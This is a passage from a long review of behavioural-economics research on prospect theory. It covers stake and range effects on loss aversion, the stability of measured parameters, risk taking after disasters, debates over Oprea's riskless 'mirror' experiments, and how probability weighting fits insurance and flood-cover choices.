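The results differ most at 10 dollars or euros, where 64% of one group accepted and 76% of the other refused, although neither had real money at stake. The better weighting method cannot explain this, because these simple choices involve no estimate of λ. The choice of subjects might explain it, since Chapman and colleagues also found that the American public accepted small bets far more readily than students did.

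For catastrophes, how much λ rises with the stake matters more than whether it rises at all. Suppose λ is 1 at a stake of $20 and 1.54 at $100, roughly as in Zeif and Yechiam's data, and keeps rising by the same factor with every fivefold increase in the stake. At a loss of 100,000 it would be almost 10, and with the 1992 weights and curvature, the household would demand about 6,000 to move to the flood plain. If λ instead rises as slowly as the median in Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's experiment, it would be about 1.4 at 100,000, and the household would demand about 700. No experiment has tested losses large enough to show which projection is closer.

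At ruinous stakes, refusing a coin flip is no longer good evidence of loss aversion. A household that owns 150,000 and has logarithmic utility would risk losing 100,000 on a coin flip only if it could win at least 300,000. Dividing the gain by the loss gives an apparent λ of 3, although the household follows expected utility and has no loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam suggest that diminishing utility of wealth could explain part of the stake effect in their data. That explanation is unlikely at $100, because a person with logarithmic utility who demanded a possible gain of $154 to risk losing $100 would have to own only about $285.

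### The range of gambles on offer

In a 2007 brain-imaging study, Sabrina Tom and colleagues offered people coin flips with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, and found a median λ of 1.93. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2014), Walasek and Stewart suspected that the unequal ranges produced this result.

They based their prediction on *decision by sampling*, a theory in which people have no fixed value function. A person judges an amount by comparing it with a sample of other amounts from memory and counting how many are smaller. If the sample is $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 is larger than two of the five and has a value of 2/5. People compare gains with other gains and losses with other losses. In Tom and colleagues' design, a $10 loss is halfway up the range of losses and a $20 gain is halfway up the range of gains, so the two should balance, which gives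 a λ of 2.

Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges of gains and losses between groups. In their first experiment and its exact replication, a total of 705 people, after exclusions, responded to hypothetical gambles online. In a laboratory experiment with 82 people, one gamble was played out for a tenth of the stated amounts. The table shows the median λ.

| Largest gain and loss | First experiment | Repetition | Laboratory |
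|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $40, loss $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| Gain $20, loss $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |
| Gain $40, loss $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Gain $20, loss $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

In a further online experiment by Walasek and Stewart, λ rose to 2.28 with gains of up to $60 and losses of up to $20. When they swapped those ranges, λ was 1.01, although the theory predicted a value well below 1.

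In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, André and de Langhe (2021) found a flaw in the comparison. Each group's λ came from a different set of gambles, so λ could appear to change even if people's preferences did not. When they estimated λ only from gambles that every group had seen, the differences disappeared.

Diminishing sensitivity can produce such an artefact. Walasek and Stewart assumed that value is proportional to money. If value instead follows a curve that flattens as amounts grow, a straight line fitted to the wider range will be less steep. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the range divides the slope by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A person whose true λ is always 1 would then appear to have a λ of about 1.23 when gains have the wider range and about 0.81 when losses do. This could account for the apparent reversal below 1, but only part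 of the rise to 1.79.

In *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* (2021), Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Stewart accepted the criticism of their λ estimates, but pointed out that the groups still accepted the shared gambles at very different rates, in the order that decision by sampling predicts. Fixed preferences cannot explain why the groups treated identical gambles differently, so the criticism does not undermine the evidence that context affects choice.

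It is less clear that the context changed loss aversion. People who see many bad gambles might become more willing to accept any tolerable one, without changing how they weigh a dollar lost against a dollar gained. André and de Langhe noted that refusals of the shared gambles increased with the stakes at about the same rate in every group, which suggests that λ stayed the same. In a rejoinder, they called for evidence that only decision by sampling would predict.

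Ert and Erev also found that context affects choices. They gave students a list of choices between a small coin flip (win or lose 2 sheqels) and a larger one. Every list included a coin flip to win or lose 10 sheqels. When it was the least attractive of the larger gambles, 34% chose it, compared with 62% when it was in the middle.

If decision by sampling is right, people judge a loss by ranking it against a sample of other losses, which makes small gambles a poor guide to how they value catastrophes. A loss of 100,000 is probably worse than any a household can remember, so it would rank at the very bottom of the sample, as would a loss of a million. The household would barely distinguish between the two unless it had other disasters in mind, such as those from the news. None of these experiments used losses of that size.

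### The same person at different times

In *Measuring the time stability of Prospect Theory preferences* (2012), Stefan Zeisberger, Dennis Vrecko and Thomas Langer estimated the prospect theory parameters of 86 people twice, a month apart. The averages hardly changed, but about a third of the subjects had significantly different parameters the second time. In another 2012 study, Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur found some stability over time.

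Measurement noise alone can make a stable person look inconsistent. The correlation between two measurements is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of the variation in each that comes from real differences between people. If half of the variation in measured λ is noise, the two measurements will have a correlation of only 0.5 even if nobody's true λ has changed. Such noise is common. When Bleichrodt and L'Haridon repeated some close choices within a single session, the students reversed about 20% of them.

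Correlated parameters cause a different problem, because very different combinations can describe nearly the same choices. For instance, someone who always demands $200 to risk $100 on a coin flip has a λ of 2 if the exponent is 1, but 1.41 if it is 0.5. A few slightly different answers to other questions can therefore change the estimated λ from one month to the next, even though the person is just as willing to take the coin flip. For this reason, Zeisberger and colleagues warned against comparing parameters one at a time.

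Loss aversion is also hard to separate from a general habit of refusing gambles. Someone who dislikes all coin flips will refuse many of the same bets as someone who counts losses double. To show how serious these problems are, Walasek and colleagues randomly split each person's choices in Glöckner and Pachur's data into two halves and estimated λ from each. A person who ranked in the middle on one half could be among the most or the least loss averse on the other. Walasek and colleagues conclude in their 2021 reply that it is "futile to estimate λ from risky choice data".

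That conclusion is too sweeping, because an estimate that is too noisy to rank individuals can still be useful for comparing large groups. But the result does undermine retest studies as evidence of real change. If two halves of the same data give different estimates of a person's λ, a different estimate a month later does not show that the person has changed.

Comparisons between tasks suggest that people differ in loss aversion in some lasting way. In Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's experiment, λ for coin flips with known odds correlated at 0.38 to 0.44 with λ for draws from an urn with unknown odds. If half the variation in each measure was noise, the true correlation would be about 0.8. However, each student completed both tasks in one sitting with the same procedure, so the correlation may partly reflect a consistent way of answering.

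In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019) asked 360 European car buyers about two different tasks, a series of coin flips and the prices at which they would buy and sell a model car. The two measures of λ had a correlation of 0.55. When Zeif and Yechiam put the coin flips in random order and replaced the car with a lottery ticket, the correlation was only 0.16. Ordered lists may have inflated the first correlation, since someone who searches each list for the best bargain will look loss averse on both.

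### Risk taking after a disaster

If a catastrophe changes people's loss aversion, a coefficient (λ) measured beforehand will mispredict how they respond to the next one. However, the best-known studies of disaster survivors measured willingness to take risks, not λ.

Lionel Page, David Savage and Benno Torgler (2014), in *Variation in risk seeking behaviour following large losses*, studied homeowners at the edge of the area that flooded in Brisbane in 2011. They offered each a choice between $10 and a scratch card with a small chance of winning $500,000. Flood victims who faced large losses in property value were 50% more likely to choose the card. Houses on either side of the flood line were otherwise similar, so the flood plausibly caused the difference.

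Chie Hanaoka, Hitoshi Shigeoka and Yasutora Watanabe (2018), in *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, used surveys that asked the same people, before and after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, how much they would pay for a hypothetical lottery ticket. Men in places where the earthquake was stronger became more willing to take risks, and the effect was almost as large five years later. These men also gambled more. Women showed no such pattern.

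Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah (2015) found the opposite in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*. In games they ran for real money in rural Indonesia, people who had recently suffered a flood or an earthquake took fewer risks. The victims also thought another disaster was more likely, and Cameron and Shah believe this made them more cautious.

The three studies differ in country, method and the kind of harm people had suffered, so their seemingly conflicting results may be compatible. The same person could buy a lottery ticket because they are desperate to recover a loss and avoid other risks because they expect another flood.

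Neither result requires a change in λ. Suppose a homeowner has lost $100,000 in a flood and still measures gains and losses from their wealth before it. With the 1992 parameters, including λ = 2.25, the value of a sure $10 falls from 7.6 to 5.0, because $10 makes little difference to such a large loss. The value of winning $500,000 rises from about 104,000 to 142,000, because the prize would erase the loss and leave a gain of $400,000. The prize was worth about 13,600 times as much as the sure $10 before the flood and is worth about 28,500 times as much afterwards, so the scratch card becomes about twice as attractive relative to the cash.

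Page and colleagues interpret their result as risk seeking after a loss. Decision by sampling could also explain it, because the price of a scratch card will seem smaller to a person who remembers a huge loss. To tell whether a disaster changes λ, researchers would have to measure the reference point and the value function before and after it, along with the probability people assign to another disaster.

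### Do losses generally matter more than gains?

Gal and Rucker (2017) make the broadest challenge to loss aversion in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*. They reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, tend to have more impact than gains, though they can in particular contexts. In a Scientific American article, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, Gal wrote that price increases do not affect consumers more than price cuts do, and that warnings about losses are no more persuasive than promises of gains.

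Their best argument about gambles is that refusing a bet also means doing nothing. People who prefer to leave things as they are will refuse bets at even odds whether or not they dislike losses. If so, people should accept more bets when the choice has no obvious default, and sometimes they do. In one survey, 45% agreed to play a coin flip that would win $2,000 or lose $500. In an earlier study, Ert and Erev offered the same gamble as a choice against a sure $0, and 78% chose the gamble.

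Mrkva and colleagues, writing partly in reply, surveyed the car buyers and also used four surveys with 17,360 randomly chosen American adults. Only about 5% would accept an even chance of winning or losing $20, and about 4% would accept the same bet for $100. The samples included more than 3,000 millionaires. Only 22% of the millionaires offered an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 accepted, which ordinary risk aversion cannot plausibly explain because such sums are trivial to them.

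Mrkva and colleagues also cite at least ten articles in which people were loss averse when choosing between two gambles, neither of which was the status quo. In their own surveys, more loss-averse people kept more of their wealth in bonds, which they usually had to actively choose to buy. But the relationship was tiny (0.04 standard deviations), and loss aversion did not clearly predict how much people held in stocks.

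The acceptance rates are misleadingly low because every survey listed the losses in increasing order. When Zeif and Yechiam repeated the $100 list online, 7% accepted the even bet. When they put the losses in random order and centred them on the gain, 27% accepted it in one experiment and 34% in another. The design of the list therefore explains much of the extreme caution at $100, but most people still refused the bet.

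At small stakes, the list of gambles seems to account for nearly all of the measured loss aversion. When Zeif and Yechiam used the original set of gambles but happened to show the even $6 bet first, 53% of people accepted it. Mrkva and colleagues' car buyers averaged a λ of only 1.12 for gambles of about that size. In 2025 Yechiam and Zeif re-analyzed earlier meta-analytic data in *Loss aversion is not robust*, extending their criticism to the published literature.

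The evidence therefore supports Gal and Rucker for sums of a few dollars and Mrkva and colleagues for sums of $100 and above, though with a λ nearer 1.5 than 2.25. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) also take a middle position in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, calling Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their overall message worthwhile.

An experiment that made the gamble the default could separate inertia from loss aversion. Each person would already hold a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $100, and could give it up for free. Inertia would lead people to keep the bet, while loss aversion would lead them to give it up. Showing each person only one bet would prevent other bets in a list from influencing the choice.

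Researchers would also need to separate a dislike of losses from a dislike of risk at large stakes. They could offer the same people a gamble that might lose money and another with the same spread of outcomes, all of them gains. Raising the stakes would give evidence of stronger loss aversion only if it increased caution more in the first gamble than in the second. Existing comparisons do not clearly show this. When Bleichrodt and L'Haridon raised the stakes from €10 to €2,000, refusals rose from 76% to 80% for gambles that could lose money and from 68% to 78% for gambles that could not.

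To apply to catastrophes, such tests would have to use uneven odds. Ert and Erev used 90 choices between gambles whose outcomes were not equally likely. When the options had similar expected values, people chose the riskier one only 41% of the time, which suggests some loss aversion. But this loss aversion was absent in the early rounds and disappeared in a further experiment that included some clearly better options. The stakes in the first experiment were also only a few dollars, so the choices were still very different from facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a house.

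## Whether the measured parameters are preferences or errors

A person who pays $5 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100 may want the protection that much, or may have misjudged what it is worth. The weighting curve fits the payment equally well in both cases. In a *Reply to Data Colada*, the economist Ryan Oprea calls these the two classical interpretations of prospect theory. The theory describes either people's tastes for risk or the shortcuts they take because working out the value of a gamble is hard. The difference matters for rare disasters because a clear explanation of the risk may correct an error but should not change a taste.

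### How imprecise perception bends the curve

Suppose a household reads that its chance of a flood is 1 in 100, but takes in only a rough impression of the number. Because the impression could be wrong, the household also relies on a prior, its general idea of how likely things are, which here is 50%. If it gives the impression nine times as much weight as the prior, and the impression is right on average, its average estimate is

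0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

This is almost six times the stated chance. For a 99% chance the same calculation gives 0.941, which is too low. The household therefore overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, even though it has no special feelings about risk. Averaging is a sensible way to handle an unreliable impression because it reduces the typical error across all the chances a person meets, but it predictably overestimates the chances of the rarest events.

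If people average log odds instead of probabilities, the result is

ln[w / (1 − w)] = γ ln[p / (1 − p)] + (1 − γ) ln[m / (1 − m)]

where m is the centre of the prior and

γ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

σ² is the variance of the noise in the impression, and τ² is the variance of the log odds the person expects to encounter. This is the linear in log odds formula again, but likelihood sensitivity now measures how precisely someone perceives a probability. The average sensitivity of 0.68 and elevation of 0.98 in Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis correspond to a prior centred on 48%.

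*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) lists several models in which people produce the fourfold pattern by adjusting noisy impressions towards a prior. They include models by Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford, by Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin, and by Ferdinand Vieider. Pavlo Blavatskyy showed in 2007 that people can produce the pattern even more simply, by making random errors but never naming a price outside the range of possible outcomes. They can then undervalue a 1% chance of $100 by at most $1 but overvalue it by up to $99.

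Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) looked for signs of imprecision by asking people how likely it was that the decision they had just made was not their best one. They call this *cognitive uncertainty*, and they attribute much of probability weighting to it. In their account, uncertain people respond too little to changes in the odds and fall back on a default answer.

The noise account does not determine how much weight a very rare event gets. With the 90% and 10% shares used above, averaging probabilities gives a 1 in a million chance a weight of about 0.05, while averaging log odds with a sensitivity of 0.68 gives it 0.00008. The account also does not always predict overweighting. With the same sensitivity, a person whose prior is centred on 1 in 1,000 would treat a stated 1 in 100 as about 1 in 200.

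### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea tested the error interpretation by taking the risk out of gambles and changing as little else as possible. Subjects saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box opened at random, which gave them a 90% chance of $25. In the *mirror* version, they received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A mirror has a correct price, so anyone who values it differently is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

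In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors online. Eight of the lotteries gave a 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% chance of winning or losing $25, and they produced the usual fourfold pattern. Their mirrors involve no probabilities but produced the same pattern, 97% as strongly. The median difference between a subject's valuations of a lottery and its mirror was zero for all 12 pairs.

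Subjects also showed loss aversion with both lotteries and mirrors. In two tasks, half the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15, and subjects chose how large a gain the other half had to hold to make the set worth taking. Their answers for lotteries implied a λ between 1.5 and nearly 2, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong for mirrors. Someone who demands $18 to offset a $10 loss in a mirror would turn down a set with 50 gains of $16 and 50 losses of $10, even though it pays $3 for sure.

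People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of subjects showed them in lotteries alone. The patterns were stronger among people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions or doubted their own choices. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the cause. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of thinking a valuation through and settle for a rough one.

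Oprea also ran the experiment with 113 students, who had more training and stakes five times as high. Their fourfold pattern was weaker with both lotteries and mirrors. It was 82% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, while loss aversion was only 54% as strong. Loss aversion is therefore more likely than probability weighting to be partly a real preference. But Oprea warns that risk may make a problem harder. If so, people would make more mistakes with lotteries than with mirrors even if they were not averse to losses.

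### Confused subjects or real shortcuts

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu (2025) re-analysed Oprea's data and attributed the result to confusion, in a critique that Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. Before valuing the boxes, subjects answered four questions about lottery payments and four about mirror payments, and 75% of the subjects made at least one mistake. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of mirrors equalled the mirrors' expected value, while the median valuation of lotteries followed prospect theory.

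In Oprea's experiments, 21% of subjects also gave answers that make no sense under any theory, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. About 3% did so in earlier studies.

Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose one subject in ten picks a price at random between $0 and $25, and the rest give the exact expected value. The average price of a 10% chance of $25 will be $3.50 instead of $2.50, and the average price of a 90% chance will be $21.50 instead of $22.50.

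The distortion is much larger for rare events. Suppose 99 people would pay 100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000, and one person picks a random amount between zero and 100,000. The average will be about 600, six times the fair premium, although the median is still 100.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the result disappeared because the critics switched from means to medians, not because they removed confused subjects. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, mean mirror valuations still differed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task. The correlation between mirror and lottery valuations was about as strong as before.

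Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach. Subjects had to correct each mistake before continuing, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Subjects who made more mistakes also showed a stronger pattern in lotteries, and mistaking mirrors for lotteries cannot by itself explain that.

The averages are weaker evidence than they seem. If one in eight of the subjects without mistakes answered at random, and the rest priced mirrors exactly, the average price of a mirror worth $2.50 would be $3.75. Oprea also points out that about three quarters of subjects' departures from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts. But in the eight tasks with a single gain or loss, random prices spread evenly over the scale would depart in that direction more than 80% of the time. Carelessness could also explain the correlation,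 since someone who answers carelessly about lotteries will probably do the same with mirrors.

Oprea accepts part of this. The reply to Data Colada describes such "measurement error" as the behaviour that mirrors are designed to measure. The remaining disagreement is about how common it was in the experiments that prospect theory is based on. The gap between 21% and 3% suggests that it was much rarer there. Tversky and Kahneman also reported medians, which a few careless answers barely affect.

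A choice between two options avoids the problem, because random answers push the results towards an even split instead of towards overweighting. In such an experiment, Wu found that people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. However, Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which people chose almost identically in the two versions.

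Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, raises a different objection, that even if mirrors do produce the same patterns as lotteries, this supports rather than refutes probability weighting and loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky drew on the way people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, none of which involves risk. They also wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", so they never presented the weights as rational.

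Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word only for a ranking that reflects what is good for the person, while economists commonly use it for whatever people choose. Wakker defends prospect theory as a description of choices. That defense does not extend to the view, which Wakker does not hold, that people would stand by their probability weights after thinking clearly.

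### Three ways to detect a mistake

The critique and Oprea's reply were still working papers in March 2026, when Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, reported new experiments with more than 4,000 people. The group includes Charles Sprenger, who worked with Douglas Bernheim on the rank experiments. They call a choice *improvable* if someone who had the same information, knew the chooser's aims and could pursue them perfectly would choose differently.

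In the main experiment, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above or $1 below the gamble's expected value, so a person who cared only about expected value would take the sure amount half the time. In other tasks, the experimenters multiplied both options' probabilities by 0.2 to test for the *common ratio effect*, in which people become more willing to take the riskier option when both probabilities shrink, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problems with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000. Riskless versions replaced the gamble with a certain payment that subjects had to calculate, such as 0.8 × $30.

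Bernheim and colleagues used this experiment to compare three methods of identifying improvable choices:

- *Characterization assessment* excludes choices by people who misunderstood the options. Some subjects filled in a table of chances and payments before each choice, and 11% of the tables for risky tasks contained an error. People took the sure amount 75% of the time when their table was correct and 67% when it was not, so this method does not treat caution as a mistake.
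- *Decision confidence* excludes choices that people doubt. Subjects took the safer option in only 43% of risky choices when they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, and in 78% of the others. By this method, a lack of caution is the mistake.
- *Pattern matching* is the method behind Oprea's mirrors. It treats a pattern as a mistake if the pattern also appears where it is plainly wrong. Subjects who had not filled in tables chose the equivalent of the sure amount in 64% of riskless tasks, not far below the 76% in risky tasks, so this method counts caution as a mistake.

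The conflict arises because low confidence and matching patterns can both have causes other than a mistake. People often doubt a risky choice because they do not know how the gamble will turn out. In a follow-up experiment, this was the top-rated reason for half of the risky choices subjects were asked to explain. For only 22%, the top-rated reason implied that a better choice might exist. Pattern matching gives the wrong answer when people mistake a riskless task for a risky one and apply their usual attitude to risk. Characterization assessment avoids both problems but misses many mistakes. About a quarter of the plainly wrong choices in riskless tasks came from people whose tables were correct.

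The table shows how much the match between risky and riskless tasks depends on participants' understanding. The last two rows come from another experiment that used the same display for both kinds of task, as Oprea's did. A neutral result is 50% for the sure option and zero for the common ratio effect.

| Subjects | Sure option, risky | Sure option, riskless | Common ratio effect, risky | Common ratio effect, riskless |
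|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table before choosing | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Table before choosing | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| No mistakes on comprehension questions | 81% | 49% | 16 points | 0 points |
| At least one mistake | 75% | 58% | 10 points | 4 points |

The subjects who understood the tasks best were cautious about risky options and neutral about riskless ones. This undermines Oprea's argument that mistakes on the comprehension questions mainly identify people who make little effort. If low-effort subjects relied on shortcuts that create the patterns in risky tasks, those patterns should be weaker among subjects who made no mistakes, but they were slightly stronger.

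These results are strong evidence against using mirrors to prove that a risky choice is a mistake, but they don't prove that the probability weights are preferences. Imprecise perception could still distort how people value a lottery, because a lottery has no correct price to calculate, whereas an attentive person can calculate exactly what a mirror pays. Bernheim and colleagues tested only gains with a chance of at least 2%, so they did not measure loss aversion or the overweighting of unlikely losses.

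Other evidence suggests that some departures from expected utility are mistakes by people's own standards. Oprea cites work by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, and by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, in which people endorsed the principles of expected utility but violated them in their choices.

### What each interpretation predicts for a remote disaster

If the weights are tastes, a clearer explanation or more time to think should not change the premium a household will pay to insure against a 1 in 1,000 risk it already understands. If they come from imprecise perception, a clearer explanation should move them towards the true probability. In the log odds version of the model, halving the variance of the noise raises sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.81. This lowers the weight of a 1 in 1,000 chance from 0.0090 to 0.0037, and the weight of a 1 in a million chance to a sixth of its original value.

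The effect on insurance depends on whether the curvature of the value function is also an error. With β fixed at 0.71, the household would pay at most about 130 to insure against a possible loss of 100,000. Halving the noise lowers that maximum to 38, and removing the noise lowers it to 6, far below the fair premium of 100. But people may perceive amounts of money as imprecisely as they perceive probabilities. If clear thinking also made value proportional to money, the household would pay up to 100. Because the two errors offset each other, correcting only the noise in perceived probabilities could leave the household worse protected than correcting neither.

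Clearer information could also make some people more cautious. In McClelland and colleagues' experiment, some people bid nothing for insurance against a 1% chance of loss, while others overpaid. If those who bid nothing started out believing that such losses almost never happen, clearer information should raise their bids and lower the bids of those who overpaid, bringing the two groups closer together. If both groups were expressing tastes, clearer information should not narrow the gap.

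The evidence on whether clearer thinking changes people's choices is mixed. The patterns were stronger among hasty subjects and weaker among Oprea's students, which fits the error interpretation, but neither comparison isolates the effect of time or clarity. Oprea also cites a 2009 study by Gijs van de Kuilen in which probability weighting declined with experience. However, several experiments found that telling people a lottery's expected value hardly changes how they evaluate it. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiment, writing down every chance and payment before choosing barely reduced caution or the common ratio effect in risky tasks.

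Practice is an especially poor way to test whether the weight people give to catastrophes is an error. Most people would never see the rare loss while practising, so if they give it less weight afterwards, they may have made a new mistake rather than corrected an old one. A cleaner test would tell people the exact probability, give them no feedback, and vary only how clearly the choice is presented and how long they have to decide. It would also need probabilities much smaller than 10%, the lowest Oprea tested.

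## How well the parameters predict insurance and preparedness

Many people overpay to insure against modest losses and go without insurance against disasters. In the lower-risk parts of the United States, where flood insurance is optional, fewer than 5% of households have it, yet people commonly buy extended warranties on washing machines. Overweighting small probabilities can explain why people overpay, but it also wrongly predicts that they will be most eager to insure against the rarest losses.

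### Overpaying to cover modest losses

The clearest evidence of overpaying comes from deductibles, the part of each claim that customers pay themselves. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most buyers of home insurance chose a low deductible, even though the extra premium was well above the expected saving. Expected utility can explain many of these choices only if buyers have a coefficient of relative risk aversion in the hundreds or thousands. Studies of saving and work usually find a coefficient close to 1, the value for logarithmic utility. Even at a coefficient of 108, a 1% rise in wealth would cut the value of an extra dollar by two thirds.

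Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (*The Nature of Risk Preferences*, 2013) estimated how much of this caution comes from probability weighting. They studied the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose for car and home insurance, and used more than a million yearly records to predict each household's chance of a claim. The price a household will pay to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500 could reflect either curved utility or an inflated probability of a claim. But the two explanations imply different prices for a further cut to $250, so choices from a menu of several deductibles can distinguish them.

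The table compares the resulting weights with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for losses.

| Chance of a claim | Weight implied by deductibles | Weight on the 1992 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The close match is good evidence that the 1992 curve, which came from 25 students' hypothetical choices, also describes real insurance purchases at these probabilities, but it provides little evidence about rarer events. In each row, the weight implied by deductible choices is the probability plus 0.06. If that pattern continued down to a 1 in 1,000 chance, the weight would be 0.061, about seven times the weight on the 1992 curve.

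The data also cannot show whether people overweight a probability they know or misjudge it. A household that believes its 2% chance of a claim is 8% will choose the same deductible as one that knows the true figure and gives it a weight of 0.08.

### Households that buy flood insurance

Flood policies involve much larger losses. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) analysed the choices of more than 100,000 households insured by the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal scheme that sells almost all residential flood cover in the United States. Each household chose a deductible and a coverage limit, the most the policy would pay.

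Over 94% of policyholders chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles, and 77% bought enough cover to rebuild their home. Almost all paid more than the expected value of their policy. Expected utility theory can explain these choices only with a median risk-aversion coefficient of 108 for the deductibles and at least 112 for the coverage limits.

Prospect theory predicts flood insurance choices better than expected utility does, even with parameters taken from the 1992 experiment. It correctly predicts 56% of the deductibles, compared with 47% for an expected utility model fitted to the flood data. It underestimates coverage limits, measured as a share of rebuilding cost, by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for expected utility.

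But no single weighting curve fits both the choice of deductible and the choice of coverage limit. For a typical flood risk of 1.33% a year, the deductibles imply a weight of 0.10 and the coverage limits a weight of 0.033. The 1992 curve gives 0.048. Overweighting was therefore much weaker in the choice of coverage limit, which concerns large losses and so matters more for a catastrophe.

All these households had bought insurance, and mortgage rules require many owners in high-risk areas to buy it. Their choices cannot show how uninsured households weight the probability of a flood. If people who give floods little weight tend not to buy insurance, the average weight among buyers will overstate the population average.

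Sellers may also influence the choices. Collier and Ragin (2018) studied nearly 180,000 flood policies and found only 40 cases in which damage exceeded the home's estimated replacement cost. The average excess was $6,872, so cover for it was worth about $1.53 per household. Households that bought this cover paid an average of $71 for it. With the 1992 parameters, a household would pay at most about $9 to insure against a loss of that size and probability. Collier and Ragin point out that insurers have reasons to recommend too much cover, including higher commissions and protection against complaints that a customer was underinsured. An economist who inferred preferences from the $71 would greatly overestimate the weight these households give to rare events.

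### Why overweighting explains only half the puzzle

*Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework* (Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin, 2022) derives how probability weighting affects the amount of insurance people buy. It uses rank-dependent utility and assumes that each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before.

Suppose an insurer charges m times the expected loss. As in al-Nowaihi and Dhami's argument about rare losses, full cover is then best when

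m ≤ w(p)/p

Overweighting raises this limit above 1, its value under expected utility, and can explain why people buy full insurance at a high price. Above the limit, people buy partial cover until the price reaches a second limit, where they stop buying. Overweighting also raises this second limit.

Jaspersen and colleagues estimated preferences from an experiment in Munich in which participants, mostly students, could lose up to €20 they had earned in a quiz. With the median parameters, a person with half their wealth at risk would buy some cover at a price of up to 12 times the expected loss if the chance of loss was 1%, but only up to twice the expected loss if it was 20%. The estimate for the 1% chance is very uncertain. The limit is 2 times the expected loss if the median probability weight is replaced with the 10th-percentile weight, and 44 times if it is replaced with the 90th-percentile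 weight.

Both limits fall as the loss becomes more likely because w(p)/p is higher for smaller probabilities, a property that Jaspersen and colleagues call *decreasing relative overweighting*. The usual weighting curves have this property at every probability below about 69%, which covers nearly all insurable losses. Weighting therefore implies that if two risks have the same expected loss, people insure more against the rarer and larger one. Expected utility implies the same, so adding probability weights to it cannot explain why people do the opposite.

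In Jaspersen and colleagues' examples, washing machines fail with a probability of 25% to 29%, and the expected cost of repair is $62 to $72. Flood policies from 2014 to 2018 had a yearly claim rate of 0.87% and an average loss of $67,500, for an expected loss of $584. On the 1992 curve, full cover is worth buying at up to 4.2 times the expected loss for the flood, but only 1.2 times for a washing machine with a 25% chance of failure. The curve therefore predicts a stronger preference for flood insurance, the opposite of what people show when they buy the warranty and refuse the flood policy.

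This result is evidence against probability weighting as an explanation of underinsurance, but not against prospect theory as a whole. Diminishing sensitivity to losses, which Schmidt's reference-point model relies on, can more than offset the overweighting of small probabilities. Jaspersen and colleagues consider the evidence for diminishing sensitivity mixed, however. They also accept that people may ignore a rare loss altogether, as some laboratory subjects do, in which case the shape of the weighting curve is irrelevant.

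### Predicting the same person's choices

Most studies infer parameters from insurance purchases and then use them to explain those same purchases. Johannes Jaspersen, Marc Ragin and Justin Sydnor ran a harder test in the experiment in which 1,730 people could insure a $3 loss. They used six tables of lottery choices to measure each person's value curvature, probability weighting, loss aversion and any special preference for certainty, and then predicted how much insurance that person would buy. Each person made twelve insurance decisions, in which the chance of loss ranged from 5% to 70% and the price from 0.8 to 2.5 times the expected loss.

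The researchers excluded the 454 people who had chosen a plainly worse lottery and put each remaining person's parameters into seventeen models. They then compared each prediction with a randomly chosen level of cover between 0% and 100%. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Correlation with cover bought | How often it did at least as well as a random guess |
|---|---|---|
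| Expected value | 0.26 | 46% |
| Expected utility, measured with gains | 0.19 | 48% |
| Prospect theory, counting from current wealth | 0.02 | 38% |
| Prospect theory, counting from full insurance | −0.01 | 37% |
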